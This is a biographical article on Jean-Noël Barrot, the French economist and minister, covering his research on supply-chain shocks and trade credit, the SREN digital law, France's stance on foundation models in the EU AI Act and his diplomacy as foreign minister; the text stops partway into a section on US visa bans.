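# Jean-Noël Barrot: from economist to France's digital and foreign minister

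## Training and research in economics, to 2017

Jean-Noël Barrot, born in Paris on 13 May 1983, is a French economist and centrist politician who has been Minister for Europe and Foreign Affairs since 21 September 2024. He sat on the departmental council of Haute-Loire, in south-central France, from April 2015 to June 2017, when he became a deputy in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, for a constituency in Yvelines, west of Paris. He joined the government as minister delegate for the digital transition and telecommunications from July 2022 to January 2024, then held the same rank for Europe from February to September 2024. A minister delegate is a junior minister who runs a portfolio under a senior minister or the prime minister. He also chaired the Assembly's foreign affairs committee from July to September 2024. He belongs to the Democratic Movement (MoDem),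 a centrist, pro-European party allied with President Emmanuel Macron since 2017. He became its spokesperson in February 2018, its secretary general that December and its vice-president in July 2022.

Barrot's grandfather Noël was a deputy for Haute-Loire, and his father Jacques was a minister in several governments and a European commissioner from 2004 to 2009. Nicolas Cori noted in the French news outlet *Les Jours* that Barrot campaigned in the 2009 European elections on a list led by the centre-right UMP. In 2015 Barrot won the local seat in Haute-Loire that his father had held until 2004, and for two years he held it while working as a professor in Massachusetts.

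### Degrees and university posts

Barrot graduated from HEC Paris, a business school, in 2007 and took master's degrees in economics from Sciences Po and the Paris School of Economics in 2008. He stayed at HEC for a doctorate in finance, which sources date to either 2012 or 2013. The archive record of his thesis, *Essays in Empirical Financial Economics*, gives the date 25 October 2012. A copy of an older CV on Coursalytics, a directory of business courses, gives 2013, which may be the year HEC conferred the degree.

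In 2013 he moved to the Sloan School of Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Accounts differ on his title and on when he left. The CV lists him first as assistant and then as associate professor, and the HEC Paris faculty page, *Jean-Noel Barrot*, places the associate professorship in 2017 alone, which suggests he was promoted in his final year. Cori ends the MIT period in 2016, the last year for which the CV lists MIT courses. But 2017 is the safer date, because *Import Competition and Household Debt*, a July 2017 draft by Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, still gives MIT as his affiliation, and the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, in its biography *Jean-Noël Barrot*, has him teaching there until that year.

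HEC's announcement *The Head of French Diplomacy, Jean-Noël Barrot, to Deliver 2025 Commencement Address* dates his return to 2017, but its faculty page lists him as an associate professor from 2018. He held that post while sitting as a deputy and has been on leave from it since 2022.

### When a supplier fails

In 2016 Barrot and Sauvagnat published *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They studied production networks, the webs of suppliers and customers through which a shock to one firm can reach others, and set out to measure whether customers who lose a supplier can quickly find another. If customers cannot, that weakens the argument for what many economists had long thought, that accidents at single firms hardly matter for the economy as a whole because they average out over thousands of firms.

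It is hard to find shocks that hit a supplier but not its customers, though natural disasters come close. The two economists studied 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013, including hurricanes, blizzards, floods and earthquakes, each of which lasted under 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage in 2013 dollars. They identified links between firms using an accounting rule that requires listed American companies to name any customer responsible for more than 10% of their sales. They counted a supplier as hit when a disaster struck the county of its headquarters, and they excluded every supplier-customer pair whose headquarters were within 300 miles of each other.

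They then compared each customer's sales with its sales in the same quarter a year earlier. In simplified form, their equation is:

sales growth = β × (disaster struck a supplier a year ago) + γ × (disaster struck the firm itself a year ago) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affected all companies at once. β then measures the damage that reaches a customer firm through its supplier. The sample had 2,051 customer firms and about 80,000 quarterly observations.

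Suppliers in the path of a disaster lost between 3 and 5 percentage points of sales growth in each of the next three quarters. Their customers' sales growth, which averaged 10%, fell by 2 to 3 points, with the low about a year after the disaster. This effect is large given that the affected suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods sold. Sales did not rebound above trend afterwards, so the customers had lost the sales rather than postponed them. Investors seem to have understood this, as customers' share prices fell by about 1% around the disaster.

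Suppliers and customers may sell in the same places, so a hurricane could have reduced demand for both. To test this, Barrot and Sauvagnat looked at suppliers whose relationship with the customer had ended or had not yet begun. Disasters at those firms had no measurable effect on the customer's sales. Comparing firms within the same industry and year reduces the main estimate to 1.9 points, but it remains statistically distinguishable from zero.

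They propose input specificity, meaning how hard an input is to replace, as the mechanism. They had no direct measure of it, so they used three stand-ins: whether the supplier's industry makes differentiated goods rather than goods with an exchange or list price, how much the supplier spends on research and development, and how many patents it has.

| Sign that a supplier is hard to replace | Customer's loss, hard-to-replace supplier hit | Customer's loss, other supplier hit | Fellow suppliers' loss, hard-to-replace supplier hit | Fellow suppliers' loss, other supplier hit |
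|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated goods | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| High R&D spending | 3.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Many patents | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The figures are percentage points of sales growth, and "fellow suppliers" are firms that sell to the same customer but were not hit by the disaster. When the supplier that was hit is easily replaced, none of the losses differs reliably from zero. For customers, the contrast between hard-to-replace and easily replaced suppliers is convincing when measured by differentiated goods. When measured by R&D or patents, the gap is only about two points and the estimates have standard errors (the usual gauge of sampling noise) of 1.0 to 1.4, so those results support the idea but are not conclusive.

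An invented example shows why firms that the storm did not hit lose sales too. A bicycle maker sells 1,000 bicycles a month at €500 each. Each bicycle needs a €50 gear hub from one supplier and a €100 frame from another. A flood at the hub factory cuts deliveries to 900, and nobody else makes a hub that fits. The hub maker loses €5,000 of sales. The bicycle maker can finish only 900 bicycles, so it loses €50,000 of sales and needs 100 fewer frames. The frame maker therefore loses €10,000, although its own factory is unaffected. If the missing part had been a standard bolt, the bicycle maker would have bought it elsewhere, and only the original bolt supplier would have lost sales.

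In the example, every firm loses 10%. In the data, customers' growth fell by about 50% as much as that of the affected suppliers, and fellow suppliers' growth fell by about 95% as much. A theoretical model in which no input can replace another predicts 30% and 50%. The two economists describe their estimates as comparable to these predictions but slightly higher. The estimate for fellow suppliers is almost double the prediction, and either sampling error or something outside the model must account for the difference.

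Across the whole sample, each dollar of sales lost at a supplier was associated with $2.40 of sales lost at its customers. This figure is easy to over-interpret because it measures sales, not value added. The bicycle maker, for example, loses €50,000 in sales but also spends €15,000 less on hubs and frames.

Three other teams were studying Japan's 2011 earthquake at the same time. The American study covered many disasters over three decades, which made it easier to separate the effects of missing parts from those of missing buyers. Its result also held in a second set of supplier links, from the data provider Capital IQ, that did not depend on the 10% rule. In those data, however, a disaster at a supplier's supplier had no statistically detectable effect. The evidence is good for effects on a stricken supplier's direct customers and on those customers' other suppliers, but thin for more distant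 firms.

Barrot and Sauvagnat left open whether such chains can affect national output. In a review of the field, Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) set out the theoretical conditions under which shocks to individual firms can affect it. Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine have since renewed interest, and economists now study how the ease of replacing an input varies across industries.

### Thirty days to pay a trucker

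Firms are also linked by trade credit, the time a supplier gives a business customer to pay, which works as a short loan. On the combined balance sheet of American non-financial firms, debts to suppliers are three times as large as bank loans. A supplier with plenty of cash can wait to be paid, but a poorer rival may have to offer the same terms to win the order, and may fail before the customer pays.

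Barrot began working on this problem in the first chapter of his thesis, and the *Journal of Finance* published the result as *Trade Credit and Industry Dynamics* (Barrot 2016). In 2006 a French reform barred trucking firms from giving customers more than 30 days to pay, and payment terms in the industry fell by 15%. Using data on all French firms, Barrot compared truckers, before and after the reform, with industries that had similar customers and suppliers but did not use trucking services. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference that emerged after 2006 is the effect of the cap. A second comparison, which paired each trucking firm with a similar firm outside the industry, gave similar results.

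Unpaid customer bills fell by 4.6 percentage points as a share of truckers' assets, and cash holdings rose by 3.5 points. The probability of a trucking firm filing for bankruptcy fell by 0.6 percentage points, a quarter of its earlier level, and the effect persisted six years later. It was concentrated among firms that were small, young, indebted or short of cash, as expected if waiting for payment was causing bankruptcies. Their earnings did not drop to offset the gain, so they had apparently been bearing the risk of late payment without charging for it.

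More small firms entered the industry, starting a year after the reform capped payment terms. These firms were no less productive than earlier entrants. Long payment terms had been keeping out viable firms that lacked cash.

It is less certain how far this finding applies to other industries. Gonzalez and Dietsch, two economists writing for the Banque de France, estimate that late payment by customers raises a French company's probability of default by 25%, and by 40% when the delay exceeds a month. These effects are of the same order as Barrot's, but they concern bills paid after the deadline rather than the length of the deadline. A weak financial structure has a larger effect, raising the probability at least fourfold, and only 8% of failing companies are potentially exposed to late-payment risk. Trade credit can also strain the customers who owe the money. Bureau, Duquerroy and Vinas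 found that during the 2020 lockdown, a one-standard-deviation rise in such a firm's net trade credit position raised its probability of default by 10%.

A harder objection is that buyers may take their business elsewhere when the law shortens their credit. Liberman, in *Financial Contracting and Organizational Form*, finds that a restriction on trade credit cut the likelihood of trade by 11%, as a large retailer shifted some purchases to its own subsidiaries. France later limited payment terms across the economy, and Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Credit and Supply Chain Relationships*, find that this wider law made supplier relationships significantly more likely to end. Neither result contradicts the trucking study, which measured whether truckers survived, not whether they kept their customers, but both make it risky to treat the trucking cap as a model for every industry. Trucking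 may be a favourable case, since a manufacturer that dislikes the new terms cannot easily start its own haulage firm.

### Imports, investors and public support

Barrot studied household debt in a longer project with three co-authors, including Sauvagnat. American household debt and import competition both rose steeply in the years before the 2008 crisis, and the four economists argued that import competition contributed to the rise in debt. They used shipping costs and the mix of local industries to compare how exposed each region's factories were to foreign goods, and found that debt grew more where exposure was higher. In the 2017 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure explained 30% of the difference between regions in the growth of household leverage. The published version, Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues (2022), ties the income shock to China's entry into the World Trade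 Organization. It finds that the extra debt came from homeowners borrowing against their houses, mostly where house prices were rising fast. The borrowing cushioned the loss of income, but the economists wrote in a summary, *Did Import Competition Boost Household Debt Demand?*, that it left many households more exposed when the housing market declined. A companion paper of 2019, *The Globalization Risk Premium*, examined how globalisation affects asset prices and firms' cost of capital.

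In another chapter of his thesis, Barrot found that private equity funds with more years remaining invest in younger companies, and that those companies go on to add more patents. In a chapter with Ron Kaniel and David Sraer, he used brokerage accounts to follow small investors through the 2008 crisis. The more sophisticated investors were less likely to flee to safe assets, and earned higher returns.

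Barrot's papers published after the 2017 election tend to evaluate public policies. With Ramana Nanda, he studied the employment effects of QuickPay, a 2011 US reform that cut the time federal agencies take to pay small contractors from 30 days to 15. Two articles published in 2024, when he was a minister, deal with the labour-market effects of loan guarantees and with business closures during the pandemic. His publication list at HEC Paris ranges from venture capital to trade and includes nothing on artificial intelligence.

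Barrot has said that as a deputy he tried to let this research guide some of his decisions. In HEC Paris's 2025 announcement, he says he hopes governments will base their choices on scholars' findings wherever they can.

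## Deputy and digital minister, 2017 to January 2024

### Parliament

In June 2017 Barrot won the second constituency of Yvelines, which includes the HEC campus, with 58.3% of the second-round vote. Backed by Macron's party, La République En Marche, he beat the sitting deputy, Pascal Thévenot of the centre-right Republicans. In the Assembly he stayed close to the subjects of his research. He became a vice-chair of the Finance Committee and was one of the rapporteurs, the deputies who steer a bill through committee, for PACTE, a broad business law that parliament debated in 2018 and passed in 2019. One provision made it easier for public researchers to found companies without leaving their laboratories.

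In 2018 he and another deputy, Bénédicte Peyrol, drafted a measure against dividend stripping, in which shareholders transfer their shares around the dividend date to escape tax. He chaired a ten-member working group on reforming the Assembly. In June 2020 he and Patrick Mignola, a fellow MoDem deputy, proposed postal voting during the pandemic. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, gave him an assignment on the recovery from Covid. For most of this time he was also MoDem's secretary general, under the party's founder, François Bayrou.

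The French constitution bars ministers from sitting in parliament, so every candidate for the Assembly runs with a named substitute, who takes over the seat a month after the deputy joins the government. When Barrot became a minister in July 2022, his seat passed to Anne Grignon, but she resigned because of a legal incompatibility affecting her eligibility. No other substitute could replace her, so the constituency had to vote again. Barrot ran in the by-election himself, won it in October 2022, and a month later passed the seat to a new substitute, Anne Bergantz.

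### The digital portfolio

Barrot worked under Le Maire at the economy ministry and had only delegated powers, which covered telecoms networks, start-ups, online platforms and AI. He shared responsibility for digital education with the education and higher education ministers, and he could not handle matters involving Uber, where his sister was a communications director. In July 2023 his title became minister delegate for digital affairs, still under Le Maire.

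The post gave Barrot a role in the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2020 to promote responsible uses of the technology. He chaired it only briefly, because France held the chair when he took office and Japan took over in November 2022, according to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The partnership's profile of Barrot lists him as "Outgoing Council Chair" for 2022–2023, a position that kept France on the steering committee for another year.

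Barrot began his domestic work on AI in January 2023, when he and Sylvie Retailleau, the higher education minister, named Guillaume Avrin, a robotics specialist from the national testing laboratory, as national coordinator for AI (French government, 2023). In March he promised €120 million to extend two existing schemes and start a third for "trustworthy AI", as set out in *France 2030 : Annonces du lancement de nouveaux dispositifs* (French government, 2023).

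### The SREN law

Barrot's main bill, known by its French initials SREN, aimed to secure and regulate the digital space. He explained it to the Assembly's culture committee on the evening of 9 May 2023 and presented it to cabinet the next day. The EU had adopted two large laws the previous year. The Digital Services Act makes platforms responsible for removing illegal content once someone reports it, and the Digital Markets Act bans unfair practices by the largest technology firms. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Noël Barrot* (2023), Barrot told the committee that French law had to change for the Digital Services Act to work properly. The bill made Arcom, the French broadcasting and online regulator, the coordinator of the new system in France.

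Other parts went beyond EU law. Judges would be able to ban people convicted of online harassment from opening a new account on the same network for six months, which Barrot compared to a football stadium ban. He also wanted to apply the logic of the Digital Markets Act to cloud computing, where he said three firms held 70% of the market and used unfair practices to keep customers dependent. Further articles dealt with children's access to pornography.

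Agnès Carel, a deputy from the allied Horizons group, passed on lawyers' doubts about the harassment ban. About 80% of visits to social networks come from mobile phones, whose internet addresses keep changing, so a banned user is hard to trace. Barrot conceded that the ban would not solve every problem but defended it as a deterrent to ringleaders who harass others openly and care about their following. That is a fair answer for ringleaders, but it does not address anonymous harassers.

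Ségolène Amiot, of the left-wing party La France Insoumise, argued that technical age checks often compromise data protection and that a child could get round them with a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Barrot replied to another part of her question, about monopolies. Since early 2023, his answer on age checks had been "double anonymity". Under this system, the site receives confirmation that a visitor is an adult but not the visitor's identity, and the company that checks the visitor's age does not learn which site the visitor wants to see.

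The European Commission objected on different grounds. Under EU law, a platform is regulated mainly by the country where it is based, and the Digital Services Act leaves little room for national rules on the same subjects. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Austria, that a member state cannot impose general duties on platforms based in another. This was awkward for Barrot, who had presented the bill as a way of applying European rules. In a concession, the final text applies its age-check duties to sites based elsewhere in the EU only if French ministers name those sites in an order.

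Barrot had left the digital post by the time parliament passed the bill in April 2024, and his successor, Marina Ferrari, handled its final stages. The Constitutional Council struck down a new offence of online insult that senators had added. The law of 21 May 2024 allows Arcom to order, without first going to court, the blocking of pornographic sites that fail to check ages. It kept the ban for convicted harassers, which lasts six months, or a year for repeat offenders. The law also punishes sexual deepfakes and limits the fees that cloud providers can charge customers who leave.

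### ChatGPT and severe risk

Barrot met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in early January 2023, a few weeks after the company released ChatGPT. He told the culture committee that they had discussed paying the journalists and artists whose work trains such systems. Barrot warned that creators would withhold their work if nobody paid them, and said that Altman agreed. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT that spring, Barrot opposed doing the same in France. He told the committee that it would be senseless to read the EU's data protection law so strictly that it prevented AI development in Europe.

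Members of parliament pressed him on larger dangers. In early April, in an exchange the Assemblée nationale published as *Intelligence artificielle*, the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac read out a question on national AI strategy. Once Barrot had replied, Saulignac revealed that ChatGPT had written the question, and complained that ChatGPT had left out freedom, democracy and threats to civilisation. Barrot answered that Europe would soon have a law banning some uses of AI, allowing others subject to transparency and audits, and leaving the rest unrestricted.

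A week later the upper house debated a moratorium. In March, an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to the condensed record by the Sénat (2023), Barrot granted that the question of a pause "deserves to be asked" but rejected the signatories' answer, arguing that France had what it needed to master these tools. He called generative AI a "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a language model that recombines text without understanding it. Pierre-Antoine Levi, a centrist senator, had already told him that the description must come from trying version 3, and that version 4 was impressively sensible and precise. Barrot still repeated the description, and added Blaise Pascal's argument that machines lack will.

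In early June the deputy Jean-François Portarrieu warned of "considerable risks if we lose control" and asked what the government was doing about autonomous weapons, among other things. Barrot's reply, in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, covered French mathematics, the €1.5 billion national AI strategy and the need to balance protection with innovation, but did not mention weapons. The danger he named was that the technology might end up with "powerful private interests" on which Europe would depend.

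That was his main worry throughout 2023. At a debate on digital sovereignty on 17 April, he argued that a chatbot passes on its designers' view of the world, and that French language and culture therefore needed their own models, according to the co-organiser's summary in Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023). He did not say in any of the three parliamentary answers how likely he thought people were to lose control of AI.

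The British government put that subject on the agenda of a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which dealt with the safety of frontier models, the most capable in existence. Le Grip (2023) told her fellow deputies in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle* that Le Maire and Barrot both represented France. France was among the 28 countries that signed the closing declaration, although the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that France resisted the American and British focus on frontier risks. Computer Weekly reported that Le Maire called the meeting "timely, useful" when he spoke to reporters on the last day. Little of what Barrot said at Bletchley appears to be on record.

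### The dispute over foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its rules depended on how a system would be used, so one that sorts job applications would face strict duties and a video game almost none. A foundation model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, fits badly into this scheme because its developer does not know what customers will do with it.

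In response, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to place duties on the developers of all foundation models. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

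Before the vote, Barrot told Politico that Parliament's position was "excessive" and could stop European companies from building systems like ChatGPT, AI Business' *France* reported. Weeks earlier, on 9 May, he had told deputies that he hoped legislators would strengthen the draft. The two statements can be reconciled. In May he was talking about copyright, privacy and disinformation, and he complained to Politico that the law still did not cover them. He found the burden on those who build models excessive.

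In autumn the three EU institutions negotiated the final text. Spain, which chaired the Council of member states, proposed two tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. France and Germany opposed this, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that at a technical meeting on 9 November, member states spoke against any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early.

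The French government then set out its alternative with Germany and Italy in a "non-paper", an informal negotiating document. It bears the names of the three states and of no minister, so it is evidence of the French position and does not show how much of it Barrot wrote. In France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments reject "un-tested norms" for foundation models and ask for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Their scheme would work as follows:

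- Each developer publishes a model card, a document describing what the model can do, its limits, its intended use and the results of bias studies and security tests.
- A European AI governance body helps write guidelines and may check the cards. Companies can report breaches to it.
- Nobody faces a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency rules and do not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

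The word "mandatory" applies to the card. Under the paper's wording, a developer whose tests revealed a serious danger would have to describe the tests, but would not clearly have to remove the danger before release.

The argument for the French line starts from the claim that harm comes from how AI models are used. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). People write malware in C, and the law bans the malware, not the language. Europe also had little time. In *La tech est la meilleure chance de la France*, a June interview with Barrot, Rolland (2023) pointed out that of the 11 generative AI start-ups then worth over $1 billion, ten were American or Canadian and one was in Israel. Barrot replied that it was "unthinkable" for Europe to depend on foreign companies for a technology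 that would spread through the whole economy. A large American firm can absorb the cost of heavy testing and paperwork, but Mistral was only a few months old.

Critics answered that some risks are already in the model. If it can help someone plan an attack, or has learned a bias, every product built on it may inherit the problem, and the small firm that builds the product cannot inspect or redo the training. The comparison with the programming language C fails here, because C has not learned anything that its makers could test for. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, adds in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models directly, so a model can be a product in itself. The institute overstated its case when it called the three governments' plan a complete exemption, because the plan would have made model cards compulsory.

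Small businesses did not all support the French position either. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) cites the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 members, among those who wanted rules for foundation models. If a model's developer has no duties, the firms that use the model may have to answer for its faults. In an interview with Visser (2023) in *AI Act*, Daniel Privitera, who heads a German centre on AI risks, argued for strict rules on only the strongest models. That would have spared most start-ups, yet the three governments expressly opposed a two-tier system. They may have opposed it because Mistral hoped to compete with the strongest models, but their opposition is hard to reconcile with an argument about protecting small firms.

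The other charge was lobbying. Cédric O, Barrot's predecessor as digital minister, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the chair of an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale (2026). He had publicly attacked Parliament's draft in terms similar to Barrot's. He also sat on the generative AI committee that the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up on 19 September 2023 to advise the government. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led that committee, according to the Ministère de la Culture (2023).

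On 20 December Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked Barrot how someone with such interests could advise the state, and accused O of having shaped the French position on the Act. Barrot answered that an independent authority polices former ministers' conflicts of interest. He denied that private interests had dictated French policy, saying "We listened to all stakeholders" and that the general interest was the only guide (Sénat, 2023). He defended European innovation, arguing that "technological domination precedes economic domination and political domination".

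His views on dependence go back at least to April, which counts against the idea that Mistral's lobbying produced them in the autumn. But he gave no reason of his own for keeping O on the committee, and even if he sincerely believed in European champions, ministers could still have taken too much of their advice from one of those companies.

By then the negotiators had reached a deal, on 8 December. Breton (2023), the commissioner in charge, said in *The European AI Act is here!* that the final round lasted 37 hours. The deal kept legal duties for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Developers must document them, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The law therefore included the two tiers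 that France had opposed. Codes kept a smaller role, as a way for developers to show that they meet binding duties, and open-source models below the top tier received exemptions.

Barrot told senators on 20 December that discussions on the text were continuing. He left the digital post on 11 January 2024 and was out of government when member states, including France, approved the agreement at the start of February.

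Under the Act, the duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

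## European affairs and foreign minister, February 2024 to summer 2026

After four weeks outside government, Barrot returned on 8 February 2024 as minister delegate for Europe under the foreign minister, Stéphane Séjourné, in Gabriel Attal's government. The European Parliament elections were four months away, and foreign attempts to influence them became his most visible subject.

### Russian sites before a European vote

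Four days after Barrot's appointment, Séjourné revealed that VIGINUM, a French state service, had found a network of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM has detected foreign online manipulation since 2021 and reports to the prime minister, so Barrot had no part in the discovery. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites, which its analysts watched from September to December 2023. The sites had once covered local news from Russian and Ukrainian towns. The day after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they switched to the occupied Ukrainian territories, and later to western countries that support Ukraine. They published nothing original and copied pro-Russian material in bulk.

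VIGINUM then traced much of the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2024), TigerWeb's methods strongly resembled those of Inforos, a network already under EU sanctions. The ministry inferred that the company could be a contractor for Russian influence operators, but this does not show that Moscow ordered the work.

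On 29 April, beside his German and Polish counterparts, Barrot said that French investigators had found 31 more sites. He asked social networks to block any site taking part in a foreign operation. Bloomberg's *France Says Almost All EU States Target of Russian Propaganda* (2024) reported that, according to the ministry, pro-Russian propaganda had targeted 25 of the EU's 27 member states. These figures don't measure how many voters read the sites.

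The Local's *France on alert for social media disinformation ahead of European polls* (2024) reported that, the week before, he had called for the European Commission to press platforms to be as vigilant as possible during the campaign, on election day and in the silence period just before it, when candidates must stop campaigning. He also planned to summon the main platforms to present their plans for France. He cited Slovakia, where a fake audio recording of a pro-EU candidate had spread during the silence period in September 2023. A fake released then is hard to rebut in time. A populist party critical of the EU won that election, but that does not show the recording changed the result.

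France also wanted the EU to sanction anyone who spreads or finances Russian disinformation, a demand that Table.Media's *Disinformation* (2024) attributes to Séjourné. Barrot argued for the sanctions publicly, saying that France was being "pounded" by disinformation. The Record listed the Baltic states, the Netherlands and Poland among the supporters. The EU created a sanctions regime against Russian destabilisation in October 2024.

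The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan (2026), a French government planning body, counts 25 operations that VIGINUM identified around the 2024 elections. None appears to have decided a result. Barrot had also worried about abstention, but French turnout rose slightly, to 51.5%.

### A minister under the president

Macron dissolved the National Assembly on the night of the European elections, which the far-right National Rally had won in France. Barrot regained his Yvelines seat in July and became chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee on the 20th. The Attal government had resigned but was still handling day-to-day business, so for two months he chaired the committee that scrutinises the foreign ministry while he was still one of its ministers.

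On 21 September he became foreign minister in Michel Barnier's government, replacing Séjourné, who was leaving for the European Commission. He again gave up his seat to Anne Bergantz. François Bayrou, his party leader, kept him on after succeeding Barnier in December 2024, and so did Sébastien Lecornu in autumn 2025.

France's foreign minister has less power than the title suggests. Under the constitution, the president commands the armed forces, negotiates and ratifies treaties, and accredits ambassadors. The government determines the nation's policy, but since Charles de Gaulle's presidency the president has by custom led on diplomacy and defence. The foreign minister runs the diplomatic service, negotiates in Brussels and explains the president's choices. In *Impact for our partners and for French citizens alike*, a foreword for France's technical cooperation agency, Barrot describes the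 aims of French partnership policy as "set by the President of the Republic".

When American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, Barrot objected before Macron did, saying that the operation violated the principle of not resorting to force. Macron said in a message that day that Venezuelans could only rejoice, and did not criticise the United States. Two days later he told the cabinet that France did not approve of the method. Until then, few people could be sure that Barrot's objection was French policy.

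### Ukraine, Palestine, Iran and Greenland

The division of labour was the same on Ukraine. More than 30 countries have pooled their military planning in a "coalition of the willing" meant to guarantee a future peace. Barrot (2026), in *Rencontre ministérielle en format « Weimar + »*, credited the initiative to Macron and the British prime minister. Much of his own work on Ukraine was in the EU's council of foreign ministers. On 16 March 2026 the council sanctioned people it holds responsible for the massacre at Bucha, as well as Russian propagandists, one of them a Franco-Russian citizen. The next day, in a Berlin discussion that the ministry published, Barrot said Europe could not exclude direct talks with the Kremlin "when time is ripe".

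Macron also decided to recognise a Palestinian state, and announced this on 24 July 2025. Four days later Barrot opened a UN conference in New York on the two-state solution, chairing it with the Saudi foreign minister. The conference's declaration set out steps towards a Palestinian state and called on Hamas to disarm. The General Assembly endorsed the declaration on 12 September by 142 votes to 10, with 12 abstentions, and Macron formally recognised the state ten days later. This was a diplomatic success, though the Gaza ceasefire that October came from an American plan.

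Barrot worked with his British and German counterparts on Iran. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the three ministers met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva to seek a return to negotiations. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites two days later. On 28 August, the three governments triggered the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Any permanent member can veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the process, and the sanctions returned in late September.

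During the 2026 war in Iran, Donald Trump threatened NATO allies with a "very bad future" if they did not help secure the Strait of Hormuz. Barrot replied in Berlin that France would join an international mission only once the area was calm and after talks with Iran and Oman, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Participation conjointe de Jean-Noël Barrot, ministre de l’Europe et des affaires étrangères* (2026).

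The dispute with Washington spread to Europe over Greenland, a Danish territory that Trump wanted to acquire. Barrot had visited the island in August 2025. On 7 January 2026 he said that the intimidation had to stop and that his ministry was studying how France could respond. Two weeks later Trump ruled out using force and dropped a threat of tariffs against countries that had backed Denmark. Many European governments had objected, so Barrot can claim only a small share of the credit.

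### Musk and the Digital Services Act

Barrot's longest dispute with Washington was over the Digital Services Act, the EU platform law that he had worked to apply in France as digital minister. In the weeks before Trump's return to office, Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed the far-right party Alternative for Germany ahead of a German election. On 8 January 2025 Barrot told France Inter radio that the Commission should apply Europe's laws "with the greatest firmness" or return that power to member states.

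The Act makes the Commission the main supervisor of the biggest platforms and lets it fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Meeting this demand would mean rewriting the law to return that power to national capitals. It would also reopen Barrot's 2023 argument with the Commission, which had objected to French rules for platforms based in other member states.

Asked whether Europe could ban X, Barrot replied that its laws provide for closing a platform, according to AFP's *France urges European Commission to be firm against Musk interference*. The laws allow this only as a last resort. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers, then ask the regulator in the platform's home country, which for X is Ireland, to seek a temporary court order. The breach must also involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, which an owner's support for a party does not.

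The Commission declined to answer Musk's posts directly. Irish and Bayer (2025) reported in *France urges EU to get tough on Musk’s political comments* that Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy and justice, said Musk was free to express his opinions within the law. McGrath added that X had to explain how it balanced free speech against risks such as electoral interference. The Act does not stop the owner of a network from backing a party, but it requires the company to assess and reduce risks to elections, including any that its recommendation system creates. Barrot blurred the owner's opinions with the company's duties when he argued that the opinions of someone about to join a government have "a rather special value". His argument explains why Musk's posts worried Europeans, but it does not identify a rule that they broke.

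The day before Barrot's interview, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained that European laws were institutionalising censorship. Later that month, twelve European affairs ministers asked the Commission to use all its tools under the Act to protect elections, Brussels Signal (2025) reported. Benjamin Haddad, who now held Barrot's old post, signed the request for France.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and criticised the burdens of the Digital Services Act. Macron chaired the summit with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Barrot does not seem to have had a leading part. About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

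### Visa bans

In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners who censor Americans. He accused some foreign officials of acting against American companies and residents "when they have no authority to do so" (Rubio, 2025, *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*).

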